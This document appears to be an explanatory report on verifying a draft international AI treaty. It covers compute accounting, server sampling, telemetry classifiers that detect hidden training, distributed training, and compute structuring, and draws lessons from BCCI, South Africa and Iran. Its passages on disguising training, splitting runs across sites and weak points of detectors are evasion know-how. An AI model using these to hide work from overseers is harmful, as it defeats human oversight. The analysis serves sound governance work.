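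On 23 November the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk" of diversion, which is a lower standard than proof (quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, ChinaTechNews staff, 2026). Five days later, *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) carried a Bloomberg report that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. The manufacturer Gigabyte said that one 72-chip rack there was a licensed sample it had shipped to Malaysia in late 2025. Nobody has confirmed how the rack reached Shanghai, according to *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (Voltgrid News, 2026).

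Reporters discovered the shortfall by comparing two sets of records that different people had made. But comparing totals could only tell them roughly how many chips to look for. With a register of serial numbers, an inspector could have asked Megaspeed to produce each of the 50,000 chips or name its buyer.

### Balancing a month of computing

Once inspectors know which chips a site has, they can calculate how much computing those chips could have done. For the 20,000 working H100s in the invented data centre, at 40 per cent utilisation for 30 days, the sum is:

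20,000 chips × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

They then add up the jobs in the site's log and subtract the sum from the site's monthly total. An error of 2 per cent in either figure would leave about 4 × 10^23 FLOP unexplained, roughly 400 times the 10^21 FLOP that was enough for about half the innovations in Barnett's survey. The next table compares several amounts of computing with the site's monthly total.

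| Computing | FLOP | Share of the site's month |
|---|---|---|
| Draft's ban on training new models | 10^24 | 4.9% |
| Draft's ban on further training of existing models | 10^23 | 0.5% |
| Draft's monitoring threshold | 10^22 | 0.05% |
| Enough for half of Barnett's innovations | 10^21 | 0.005% |
| Published experiments behind the transformer | 4 × 10^19 | 0.0002% |

With a 2 per cent error, inspectors would notice only the first row. To notice a missing 10^21 FLOP, they would have to balance the accounts to within 0.005 per cent, which is the computing done by one of the 20,000 chips.

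Even 2 per cent may be optimistic. Utilisation varies from job to job, and if it averaged 35 per cent rather than 40, the site's capacity would be 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP lower, an error more than twice the size of a banned training run. Inspectors could avoid some of the problem by counting chip-hours, of which the site had exactly 14.4 million in the month. But they would then need to know which chips were idle, broken or waiting for a job to restart, and a site that was hiding work could overstate all three.

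Auditing over a longer period makes steady misuse easier to detect. If monthly errors are independent, a year's error is about three and a half times one month's, while a year of steady hidden work is twelve times one month's. But a single experiment is even harder to detect in a year's computing than in a month's. A longer period also doesn't help with an error that always goes the same way, such as a habit of overstating idle time, because that error grows as fast as the hidden work.

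Accounting also suits large training runs for practical reasons. A large run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks at a fairly constant rate, so an auditor can predict how much computing time it will use and notice if that time is missing from the records. Research consists of many short jobs that people often change or abandon, so the records are messier and the margin of error is wider, even though the amounts an auditor needs to detect are far smaller. A developer could also split a large run among several sites to keep each part below a threshold, which is known as compute structuring.

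A more basic limit is that the balance can reveal only computing that nobody logged. In the earlier example, the team that hid a new training method inside a medical-scan project logged all 30 of its jobs, so its 2,000 chip-hours would appear on both sides of the account and leave no gap. Of the four subgoals set out by Baker and colleagues, accounting addresses 2.A (undeclared jobs at declared data centres). It contributes little to 1.A (whether the log is true) or 1.B (whether the logged work was allowed).

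Even so, accounting could make it riskier to hide research at a declared site. The less computing time a site can leave unaccounted for, the more of its jobs a team has to log under false names instead of leaving them out. Inspectors can find false entries in ways that don't work for missing ones.

### How many servers to check

Inspectors cannot examine every server, so they need to know how many to choose. Suppose a site has *N* servers and its owner is misusing *d* of them. If inspectors check *n* servers at random, each misused server has a chance of about 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping the sample. The chance that all *d* escape is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Setting that equal to β, the chance of missing the violation that inspectors are willing to accept, and solving for *n* gives:

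n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Nuclear inspectors use the same approximation to decide how many containers of material to measure. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, β is 0.05. The table applies the formula to a site with 10,000 servers, each with eight H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Servers misused | What they could do in 30 days | Checks needed for a 95% chance | Chance of detection if inspectors check 295 once | Chance if they check 295 every month for a year |
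|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 × 10^23 FLOP | About 295 | 95% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 8 × 10^22 FLOP | About 2,590 | 26% | 97% |
| 1 | 8 × 10^21 FLOP | 9,500 | 3% | 30% |

Inspectors can catch misuse on a hundred servers by checking only 3 per cent of the site's servers, but to catch misuse on one server with the same confidence, they would have to check almost all of them. That one server could complete eight projects of 10^21 FLOP each in a month.

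Shavit (2023) applied sampling to AI training in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, an early and influential verification proposal. In his scheme, each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, and the owner would keep a detailed record of every training run. Inspectors would choose chips at random and repeat parts of the recorded runs to check that they produced matching weights. Shavit focused on large runs, for which sampling works well because a run that uses thousands of chips for months gives inspectors many chances to pick one of its chips.

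Repeated rounds help most in the middle row of the table. If each round has a chance *p* of catching the violation, *k* independent rounds have a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* chance of catching it at least once. Ten monthly rounds of 295 checks would raise the chance of finding ten misused servers from 26 to 95 per cent. This takes 2,950 checks, more than the 2,590 needed to reach 95 per cent in a single round, but the monthly rounds could also catch misuse that began after the first visit. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single misused server, inspectors would need about 100 monthly rounds, which would take more than eight years.

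The calculation for repeated rounds assumes that the misuse continues and that the owner cannot predict which servers inspectors will choose. A research team that needs one server for four days may finish before the second round. Inspectors can still detect the misuse afterwards if each check covers the server's stored records and those records are complete.

The formula also assumes that an inspector who checks a misused server will recognise the misuse. If the inspector recognises it only half the time, the number of checks needed doubles, to about 590 if a hundred servers are misused and 5,180 if ten are. If only one is misused, a 95 per cent chance of detection is impossible, because even checking all 10,000 servers would give only a 50 per cent chance. Recognition may well be the harder part of detecting prohibited research, since the inspector has to tell a new training method from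 an ordinary one.

### Telling training from other work

A job log might label one task as training and another as inference (running a finished model). In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether inspectors could check such labels without seeing any code or data.

Researchers used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, for a total of about 117 chip-hours. Some runs trained models, some used finished models to write text or recognise images, and others did unrelated work such as scientific simulation and video processing. From these examples, a program learned to classify 30-second stretches of readings as training or something else.

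The program was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It caught 98.9 per cent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1 per cent of everything else. The paper is unclear about how hard this test was, because it presents 98.2 per cent both as the result for undisguised work and as the result for the whole collection, which included 421 runs that the researchers had disguised. The figure comes from 1,396 runs, so it probably includes the disguised ones.

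Training is recognisable because the chip does more than run the model. After each forward pass through the model, it works backwards to calculate how every weight should change, which takes about twice as many operations. Training on a passage of text therefore takes about three times as much computation as reading it. A single measurement is not enough to identify training. In a separate test, 101 of 286 set-ups that were not training had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in the same range as training. The program relies mainly on how the readings change over time.

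Rahman and Tajdari also went through five rounds of trying to disguise training and then improving the program. Against types of disguise it had not encountered before, the program caught 92 per cent on average. It did best on training spread over several chips, where it caught at least 99.6 per cent. Its worst result was 43 per cent, against one type of disguise the researchers designed with full knowledge of how an earlier version worked.

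That last result creates a problem for an international agreement. The program works best if the inspected side does not know its details, but a government is unlikely to let its rival check its data centres with a secret program. If both sides examined the program first, both would have the knowledge that the most successful disguise relied on. They could perhaps agree on a family of programs and choose one at random, though nobody seems to have tested this.

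#### What inspectors would still have to trust

All these results assume that the readings are genuine. Someone who rents chips from a cloud company has little control over them. The owner of a data centre controls the whole machine, and under an agreement the owner would often be the suspect. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that the system would need:

- hardware that prevents the owner from changing the readings before the monitor receives them;
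- a digital signature on the readings, so that nobody can replace them on the way to the inspectorate;
- proof that the monitoring program is the agreed one and that nobody has altered it.

The researchers describe the remaining problem as one of hardware security, and whether engineers can solve it is an open question. In the meantime, an independent measurement would help. When the researchers put an ordinary plug-in power meter on one desktop computer, the meter's readings closely tracked the chip's own power figures during normal work. During some of the disguised runs, the meter also recorded extra activity elsewhere in the computer that the chip's readings missed.

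The tests were small compared with a real data centre. No run used more than eight chips, and all the chips came from Nvidia. The program scored over 99 per cent on undisguised work run on Nvidia chip models it had not been trained on, but an agreement with China would also have to cover Huawei's chips.

False alarms would add to the inspectors' workload. If the 3.1 per cent rate held for whole jobs, a site that ran 10,000 permitted inference jobs a day would produce about 310 false alarms daily. Inspectors could make the program less sensitive, but it would then miss more training.

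#### Why a training label does not settle the matter

Even a perfect classifier would not show whether a training job violates a research restriction, because the draft agreement allows plenty of training. It would correctly label the scan team's jobs as training, but it would give an honest medical project the same label. The two projects differ in the rule for adjusting the weights, which the readings do not reveal. Because the readings leave out such details, they also protect a company's secrets.

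Some restricted research involves no training. A team could test a more efficient way of running existing models, simulate a new chip, or have AI agents propose and criticise training methods. The classifier would correctly label all of this as inference or other work.

The method is more useful for narrower rules. If a site has declared that it only runs finished models, any training there is a violation, whatever training method is used. Inspectors could also use the readings to find jobs with false labels, and then ask to see the code for only those jobs.

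### Checking the past from operating records

Millions of chips would already be in use when an agreement began, so inspectors would have to decide whether each country's first declaration was complete. The IAEA faced a similar task in South Africa, which joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and declared a stock of highly enriched uranium. The uranium came from a pilot plant that the agency had never inspected while it was operating. Inspectors could measure the declared uranium, but they also had to find out whether the government had declared all of it.

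*Nuclear Verification in South Africa* (1995), by the IAEA officials von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, describes the work. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium into a product with more uranium-235 and a leftover with less. The uranium-235 that goes in has to equal the uranium-235 that comes out, apart from losses. Inspectors used the plant's old operating records to reconstruct how much it could have produced, and compared the result with the declaration. Their first calculations showed an apparent discrepancy. After more work on the records and the leftover uranium, the agency concluded that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have made, given the normal uncertainties in such data.

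AI inspectors could do something similar with old job schedules, electricity bills, repair records and chip purchases. A company that claimed its chips had been idle for a month would have trouble explaining a normal electricity bill. The evidence would be weaker than in South Africa, though, where inspectors could measure the leftover uranium years later and check the records against it. Once a chip has finished a job, only the records remain, and the site's owner wrote most of them.

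The inspectors in South Africa also had a cooperative government that had kept its production records and allowed wide access to its sites. Even so, they learned the most important fact from a speech in March 1993, more than a year after inspections began, when President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty. The uranium from the bombs was already in the declared stock, but the accounts could show only how much uranium the country had, not that it had once been inside weapons.

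## Linking separate sites, companies and teams to one project

Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft agreement allows outside monitored facilities, would need about five years to reach the ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Sixty-four clusters of that size would need about 29 days if they lost no time communicating:

10^24 FLOP ÷ (64 × 16 chips × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds

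The chips would cost about $32 million at 2025 prices. An inspector who visited any one of the 64 sites would find a cluster that looked legal. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation, which cuts the time a single cluster would need from five years to two. On those figures, 64 clusters would need about 11 days.

Auditors who have caught one part of a split-up project can often link the other parts to it if they can get records about them. They are much less likely to notice a link between two sites when they suspect neither. Computing jobs that train one model have to exchange data, which auditors can look for, but the parts of a research project may share only a few people, a payment and a short note.

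### Training one model in many places

Chips that train a model together normally exchange updates after every step, so developers put them in one building with very fast connections. Newer methods need far less communication. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research gave each group of chips its own copy of the model and its own share of the data. Each group trains without waiting for the others and regularly sends its weight changes to a central program, which merges them and sends back the result. The models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), one of these models had 12 billion parameters and trained across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

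A Google team designed a way to train AI that could survive hardware failures. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, dividing them into 16 independent groups kept 86 per cent of their capacity doing useful work, compared with 40 per cent for a single group. The same design would help a violator, because if inspectors closed one site, the others could continue training.

Other developers have trained models on computers that belong to strangers. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest run of this kind. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join, and up to 20 participants contributed at a time. They stopped for only 70 seconds in every 21 minutes to exchange updates. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on much weaker hardware, mostly consumer graphics chips connected over the internet. Participants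 joined 669 times and left 607 times during that run.

| Run | Model | Participants | Approximate FLOP | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | At least 70 in total, up to 20 at a time | 4.8 × 10^23 | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B, trained with Agora | 8.6 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 330 contributors over 40 days | 2.6 × 10^22 | 63% of a central H100 cluster's |

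(A token is a word or part of a word. The totals use the standard estimate of six operations per parameter for each token.)

Covenant-72B therefore used about half the computing that the draft agreement would ban. A typical participant's eight B200s are equivalent to about 18 H100s, just above the draft's limit for an unmonitored cluster. At the speed these participants achieved, 64 of them would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 45 days instead of 29, if a method tested with 20 groups also works with 64.

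The results are still far behind the best models. Covenant-72B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, and its training used about 1/200 of the compute set as the threshold in the FRONTIER Act (10^26 FLOP). *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) tested a system for scattered, mismatched chips on models of up to 1 billion parameters, and concluded that models with 70 billion or more would need new strategies. Lidin and colleagues exceeded 70 billion parameters by requiring every participant to have a powerful server.

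Agora cuts the model into seven slices and gives each participant only one, so an inspector who seized a participant's computer could not test what the full model could do. However, Pluralis Research, the company behind Agora, ran the services that admitted participants, monitored the run and saved copies of the model. Covenant-72B had a validator that chose which updates to use, and Google's method has its central program. An auditor who found one fragment of such a run should look for the computer that coordinated it.

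Article VIII of the draft would restrict research on methods like these. Pluralis has already published Agora's code, though, so a ban could slow improvements but would not take away what people can do now.

### Detecting split computing jobs

Compute structuring takes its name from a trick in banking, where people break up a large cash deposit so that the bank will not report it. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, describe three ways to do the same with computing:

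- **Sequential splitting.** A developer stops a training job before it reaches the threshold, then continues from the half-trained weights under another account or with another cloud provider.
- **Parallel splitting.** Several accounts train copies of one model at the same time and periodically share updates.
- **Masking.** A developer makes training look like other work, for example by adding fake internet traffic so that the job resembles a finished model serving users.

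They consider sequential splitting the cheapest option for a violator, since the training hardly changes and only the logistics are different.

Their method for detecting all three rests on five assumptions. The first is that fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training. The next three are that those providers can measure each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and computing without reading the customer's code, that they know who their customers are, and that they report large jobs to one another or to a regulator. The last is that developers want a new model within about 18 months. The method aims to slow secret training rather than prevent it, by stretching it to three years or more, by which time the model would be out of date.

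The provider first checks each job against thresholds for total operations, operations per second and the bandwidth between servers. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, as does any job the customer declares to be training. A job that exceeds one or two is "potentially training", and a job that exceeds none is not training. The threshold for total operations has to be well below the legal limit, because small jobs may add up to a large one. For a legal limit of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

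The second stage adds up one customer's jobs that might be training. It combines jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the combined total or speed is too high, inspectors look more closely. For example, a customer might run five jobs of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a row. Each is under the limit of 10^26, but the method would flag the customer because the total is 1.5 × 10^26.

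Seferis and Fist support the method with arguments but did not test it on real or simulated jobs. They reason that masking can only add activity to a job, such as false traffic, because a violator cannot remove the operations that training needs. They also argue that sequential splitting fails because the pieces add up to the same total at the same speed, and that parallel splitting fails because the copies have to exchange data, usually at regular intervals. The argument about masking is convincing for large jobs, and so is the one about sequential splitting if the provider knows that all the pieces come from one customer.

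Newer results cast doubt on whether network traffic would reveal parallel splitting. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that used four servers and cut communication by a factor of 500, and they expected that even a factor of 1,000 would leave enough traffic to detect at frontier scale. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates once every 30 steps and compressed each update by a factor of more than 146, so they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had sent full updates at every step. Each participant uploaded about 2 gigabytes every 21 minutes.

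An alert provider might still notice that rhythm. But the participants never contacted one another directly. Each participant uploaded its updates to a commercial file-storage service, where the others downloaded them. A rule that flags data moving between two jobs would miss this, and an auditor would need the storage company's records of who downloaded what.

Small fragments could also escape the first stage. A Covenant-72B participant might use a single server, with no traffic between servers, and would perform only about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If the server's owner did not declare the job as training, the job would fall below all three sorting thresholds under a 10^26 limit, and the second stage would not count it. Lower thresholds would help. For the draft agreement's limit of 10^24, the same reasoning gives a sorting threshold of 10^22, which would catch every fragment of a 10^24 FLOP run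 split equally into 64, but none if the run were split into 101.

Lower thresholds also mean monitoring more companies, since many more than ten can host sixteen chips. A speed limit low enough to make a 10^24 FLOP run take three years would apply to anyone with more than about 27 H100s, so thousands of ordinary customers might need a closer look. The method is therefore better suited to catching frontier-scale training than to enforcing the draft's much stricter ceiling.

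Seferis and Fist acknowledge that training with almost no communication would defeat their approach, and that splitting the work into many small fragments would make the problem worse. Developers might avoid most communication by training a model's specialised parts separately and joining them at the end. Seferis and Fist also expect better algorithms to push the thresholds down over time. Freely downloadable models concern them too, because removing a model's safety training takes little computing. They propose watching the research closely, revising the thresholds often and, if necessary, using chips whose past activity can be proven.

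### When the parts are in different countries

The second stage starts with a customer's identity. If 64 shell companies rented the 64 clusters, a provider would see 64 small customers. Somebody would have to discover that the same people controlled them all, and all the providers would have to report to a body that could combine their records. Seferis and Fist think this is technically easy but politically hard, because the United States, the European Union and China would need a common procedure.

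Missing records from one country can be enough to hide a violation. Suppose the 64 clusters were spread evenly over four countries, and three of those countries shared complete records. Auditors would find 48 clusters that had done a total of 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the ban's threshold. They would have good reason to suspect that the rest of the run was in the fourth country, but they could not confirm the total without its records.

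Daley similarly argues that a deal between the United States and China would depend on other states that host chips, cloud services and parts of distributed runs. He also expects the parties to argue about how to count a distributed run. The counting rule would determine, for instance, whether two companies that trained separate halves of a model had carried out one run or two.

### Evidence that two sites work together

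Auditors can also look for links other than network traffic. These links matter most for research, because the teams may never share a computer.

| Link | Where to look | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Payrolls, building passes, travel records, joint papers | Researchers change jobs and collaborate |
| Money | Bank transfers, grants, invoices | One funder supports many groups |
| Owners | Company registers, loan agreements, lists of directors | Investors own shares in many companies |
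| Suppliers | Chip orders, cloud accounts, delivery addresses | The industry has few suppliers |
| Code | Saved changes, copied comments, identical mistakes | Both teams copied a public program |
| Datasets | Digital fingerprints of files, identical filtering errors | Both teams downloaded a public dataset |
| Model files | Weights that closely match | Both teams started from the same public model |

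Scher suggests using financial intelligence to spot chip rentals and hiring. A research team would also have trouble altering its bank's records.

Model files can provide the strongest evidence. Two models trained separately from different random starting points will not have matching weights, even if they behave alike. Further training usually leaves most of a model's weights close to their earlier values. A close match therefore almost always means that one model came from the other or that both came from a common ancestor. If the ancestor is a public model, auditors should subtract its weights and compare only the changes each team made. When comparing code, they should likewise disregard popular public libraries and look for unusual shared details, such as a spelling mistake found nowhere else, which probably indicate a link.

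None of these links proves who was in charge. Two groups with the same funder and dataset could be competitors, and a contractor might not know what its tests were for. To show that one person or organisation directed the work, auditors would want messages assigning tasks, spending approvals, or reports sent to the same place.

### Combining weak clues

Deciding whether records from different files concern the same person or project is called record linkage. A common way to measure a clue is its likelihood ratio:

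likelihood ratio = chance of seeing the clue if the sites share a project ÷ chance of seeing it if they do not

A ratio of 1 means the clue is useless, because it is equally common in both cases. To combine clues, auditors multiply the odds before any clue by each clue's ratio. This works only if the clues are independent.

Take the invented case from earlier, in which four researchers hid a new training method inside a medical-scan project. Inspectors have caught the team and believe that an outside group did the mathematics. They have a list of 1,001 groups that could have done it. Before they look at any evidence, the odds that a given group is the partner are 1 to 1,000. They then find three clues about one university group:

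| Clue | Chance if the group is the partner | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member used to work with someone on the scan team | 60% | 3% | 20 |
| The company paid the group in the past year | 75% | 5% | 15 |
| The group's notes use the same unusual notation as the hidden code | 50% | 5% | 10 |

The new odds are 1/1,000 × 20 × 15 × 10, or 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. Any one clue alone would have left the probability at 2 per cent or less.

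Now suppose the head of the group used to run the company's research department. That one fact could explain all three clues. She would know members of the scan team, the company might well hire her as a consultant, and she could have taught everyone the notation. The first clue still has a ratio of 20, but once inspectors know about it, the other two are much less surprising. If their ratios fall to 2 and 1.5, the combined ratio is 60 instead of the 3,000 an auditor would get by multiplying the original figures, and the probability drops from 75 to about 6 per cent. Inspectors should ask whether they would have expected each new clue anyway, given what they have already found.

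A real partner would show all three of these clues only 22.5 per cent of the time, so an inspectorate that insisted on all three would miss most partners. A missing clue does lower the probability, however. If inspectors searched the notes properly and did not find the notation, the ratio for that clue would be 0.5 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.53. The probability would then be about 14 per cent, which is enough to justify more questions.

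The starting odds matter as much as the clues. Odds of 1 to 1,000 assume that inspectors already know one half of the project. If they instead searched 1,000 sites for a single linked pair, they would have 499,500 pairs to consider, and the same three independent clues would give only a 0.6 per cent probability that a pair was linked. To reach 75 per cent, they would need a combined ratio of about 1.5 million. Matching model weights might provide that, but a shared supplier would not.

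The percentages in this example are invented. An inspectorate could measure how often unrelated organisations share a clue by comparing laboratories it has already cleared. It would find it harder to estimate how often real partners share one, because it would know of few split projects, and only those that inspectors had managed to detect. It could perhaps ask friendly laboratories to set up mock split projects and see what traces they left.

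### Rules that count the fragments together

Auditors also need a rule that makes the connection between clusters legally relevant. If the law applies to each cluster separately, proof that 64 of them trained one model may not show that anyone broke it.

American banking law has two kinds of rule for split transactions. A bank must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it must add together transactions made on one business day if it knows they are by or for the same person. Its branches count as one bank. It is also a crime for anyone to split up a transaction to avoid the report, even if the money was obtained legally. In *Ratzlaf* (1994), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew splitting was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later that year.

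An AI law could copy both rules, but it would have to add up jobs over months, since a day is far too short for a training run. It would also have to add them up across all providers. The banking rule depends on what one bank knows, so a direct copy would not add up rentals spread across 64 cloud companies.

California's SB 53 already counts a developer's later fine-tuning and other major changes to a model, along with the original training, toward the model's total computing. This prevents the simplest kind of sequential splitting. The law also counts a company's revenue together with that of its affiliates (companies under common control). The draft agreement limits the size of a training run, but its definitions do not specify whether successive runs on the same model count together.

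Ownership rules are easier to apply than rules about control, but easier to avoid. Under US sanctions, a company is blocked if sanctioned people together own at least 50 per cent of it, even if the company itself is not on a sanctions list. A violator could avoid such a rule by keeping its stake at 49 per cent or putting shares in a friend's name. Neither ownership rules nor control rules would cover a university group that simply agreed to help.

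The draft agreement handles clusters better. Article II treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". Covenant-72B's participants each uploaded at no more than about 0.1 gigabits per second, so the bandwidth test would miss a similar run. The third test would cover it, whoever owned the chips, but auditors would have to prove that the chips were working on one job. Article V also forbids states from breaking up clusters or moving chips between sites to escape monitoring.

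For research, the main tool is Article VIII's ban on assistance. Because it makes each country answerable for its own part, the inspectorate would not have to prove which country led a split project. It would still have to show that the work each country assisted was prohibited. The article does not require the helper to have known this, so a contractor that ran tests in good faith could put its country in breach. National laws would probably need a defence for people in that position.

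### How BCCI divided its auditors

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), founded in 1972, shows the danger of each auditor seeing only one part of an organization. Its holding company and one of its two main banking subsidiaries were in Luxembourg, and the other main subsidiary was in the Cayman Islands. Managers ran the group largely from London, and it eventually operated in about 70 countries.

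Until 1987, Ernst & Whinney audited BCCI's holding company and its Luxembourg bank, while Price Waterhouse audited its Cayman bank. Neither firm examined the whole group. The Luxembourg authorities were formally responsible for the holding company, but it did almost all its business elsewhere. The Bank of England supervised the London branches and relied on the Luxembourg authorities to supervise the rest. BCCI hid large trading losses and bad loans by moving money between its companies and through a separate Cayman company that served as a secret bank within the bank. It also used front men to take over First American, an American bank.

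A 1992 report on the collapse by US senators John Kerry and Hank Brown concluded that Abedi had deliberately fragmented the group's structure, records, regulators and audits to evade the usual legal controls. Price Waterhouse took over the audit of the whole group in 1987, and supervisors from several countries began to meet about the bank. The fraud still took years to come out. In March 1991 the Bank of England ordered a special investigation, and Price Waterhouse reported huge fraud that June. Regulators in several countries shut the bank on 5 July.

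The main remedy was consolidated supervision, in which one authority examines a banking group as a whole. In 1992 the Basel Committee, where bank supervisors from leading economies set common standards, agreed that every international bank should have a home supervisor able to do this, with the right to collect information from the bank's foreign offices. To open a foreign office, a bank needs the consent of both the home and the host country, and the host can restrict or refuse the office if the home supervisor is inadequate. The United States had passed a similar requirement for foreign banks in 1991.

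An AI agreement could likewise require any company that does controlled research in more than one country to open the whole group's records to one inspectorate. A country could refuse to host a laboratory whose parent company was not open to inspection. This would work for a developer with subsidiaries abroad, but it would be less effective against a project whose members have no common owner. Owners can also hide, as BCCI did when it secretly controlled First American. Putting the files in one place may not produce quick results either, since BCCI was not closed until four years after a single auditor was appointed.

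### How inspectors pieced together Iran's weapons work

Iran's secret nuclear weapons work is the closest precedent for linking the parts of a state research project. According to the IAEA, Iran ran a coordinated effort, known as the AMAD Plan, until the end of 2003. The scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh led the plan, which had separate projects for processing uranium, developing a warhead and fitting a new payload into a missile. Companies that looked private bought equipment for it. One of them, Kimia Maadan, did chemical engineering for the weapons effort while also helping Iran's civilian nuclear organisation with purchases.

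Iran's leaders halted the plan in late 2003, and its staff dispersed. The IAEA reported in November 2011 that some related work had later resumed under other organisations. Fakhrizadeh worked in turn at a section of the defence ministry, a university linked to the military and a new defence research body. In 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive of AMAD documents from a warehouse in Tehran. Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, studied copies and found that officials had planned in 2003 to divide the remaining work into open and secret parts. The open parts would go to places such as universities, where they would have a plausible civilian purpose.

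Inspectors used four kinds of evidence to connect the pieces.

By 2011 the agency had more than a thousand pages of documents from member states. Handwritten notes on a letter from May 2003 connected the uranium project to the missile project. Iran said the documents were forgeries, but the agency found them credible overall, partly because more than ten countries had supplied information and the accounts agreed on people, dates and organisations.

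Iranian buyers sought high-speed switches, fast cameras and neutron sources. Each has civilian uses, but together they fit a weapons programme much better than they fit the buyers' stated purposes.

Inspectors held interviews with members of the smuggling network that had supplied Iran and with a foreign explosives expert who had worked there from about 1996 to 2002. The inspectors confirmed his stay in three separate ways, including through the expert himself.

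In 2019 inspectors took samples at a warehouse in Turquzabad, near Tehran, and found particles of processed uranium that Iran had not declared. In 2020, after months of refusals, Iran let them into two more sites, Varamin and Marivan, where they found more undeclared uranium particles. The results also supported the view that containers from Varamin had ended up in Turquzabad.

In December 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and that some activities had continued afterwards, but the agency had no credible signs of weapons work after 2009. It did not find that the later activities formed one programme. Fakhrizadeh and his colleagues worked in both the old and the new organisations, but that would also have been true if Iran had only wanted to keep its weapons scientists employed, so the overlap had a likelihood ratio not far from 1.

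On 31 May 2025, in a report its board had requested, the agency concluded that Varamin, Marivan and Lavisan-Shian, a site in Tehran that Iran had demolished by 2004, had belonged to one undeclared programme until the early 2000s. It found that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material, and that Iran had stored material or heavily contaminated equipment from the programme at Turquzabad between 2009 and 2018. Iran rejected the findings as political.

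The inspectors took more than 21 years from the halt to reach that conclusion, and they needed a stolen archive to know where to look. They also had uranium particles, which survived demolition and cleaning and have no equivalent in AI research.

The board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations on 12 June 2025, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation, and the last inspectors left in early July. A September deal to restore access broke down within weeks. By November 2025, inspectors had returned to some undamaged sites but not to the bombed enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and they could not verify what had happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent.

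## Finding sites and teams that were never declared

The inspectors in Iran used a stolen archive to work out where to look. An AI inspectorate would usually have only its list of declared sites. It could sample the servers at those sites and use their invoices to find contractors, but it couldn't visit a building it didn't know about, and hiring more inspectors wouldn't help.

Finding an undeclared site or team requires a lead, meaning information that points to a particular place or person. Someone might see the building from above, notice the project's purchases, or hear about it from a person who works there. A lead only has to justify questions or a challenge inspection. The table gives a rough judgement of the smallest project each source is likely to reveal.

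| Source of leads | Smallest project it is likely to reveal | How a project could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Tens of thousands of chips | Use a building that looks ordinary |
| Electricity records | About 1,000 chips | Share the supply of a large factory |
| Purchases and rentals | Hundreds of chips, or fewer with a complete chip register | Buy smuggled chips |
| Hiring | A team that includes several well-known specialists | Recruit unknown people |
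| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any size, but large teams are likelier to leak | Keep the team small, loyal and closely watched |
| Intelligence agencies | Any size, but unpredictably | Good security |

### What satellites can see

Epoch AI's map of AI data centres is a useful public test of remote detection. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its researchers usually start with a news story, a company announcement or a social media post. If that gives only a rough location, they search satellite images of the area. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings on it because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

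AI data centres have three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The researchers estimate how much heat each cooling unit can remove from its type, its size and the number of fans. From that they work out how much power the computers can use:

IT power = heat each unit can remove × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

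The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Dividing the result by the power needed per chip gives the number of chips. Judging by manufacturers' specifications, the heat estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, but where Epoch had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure.

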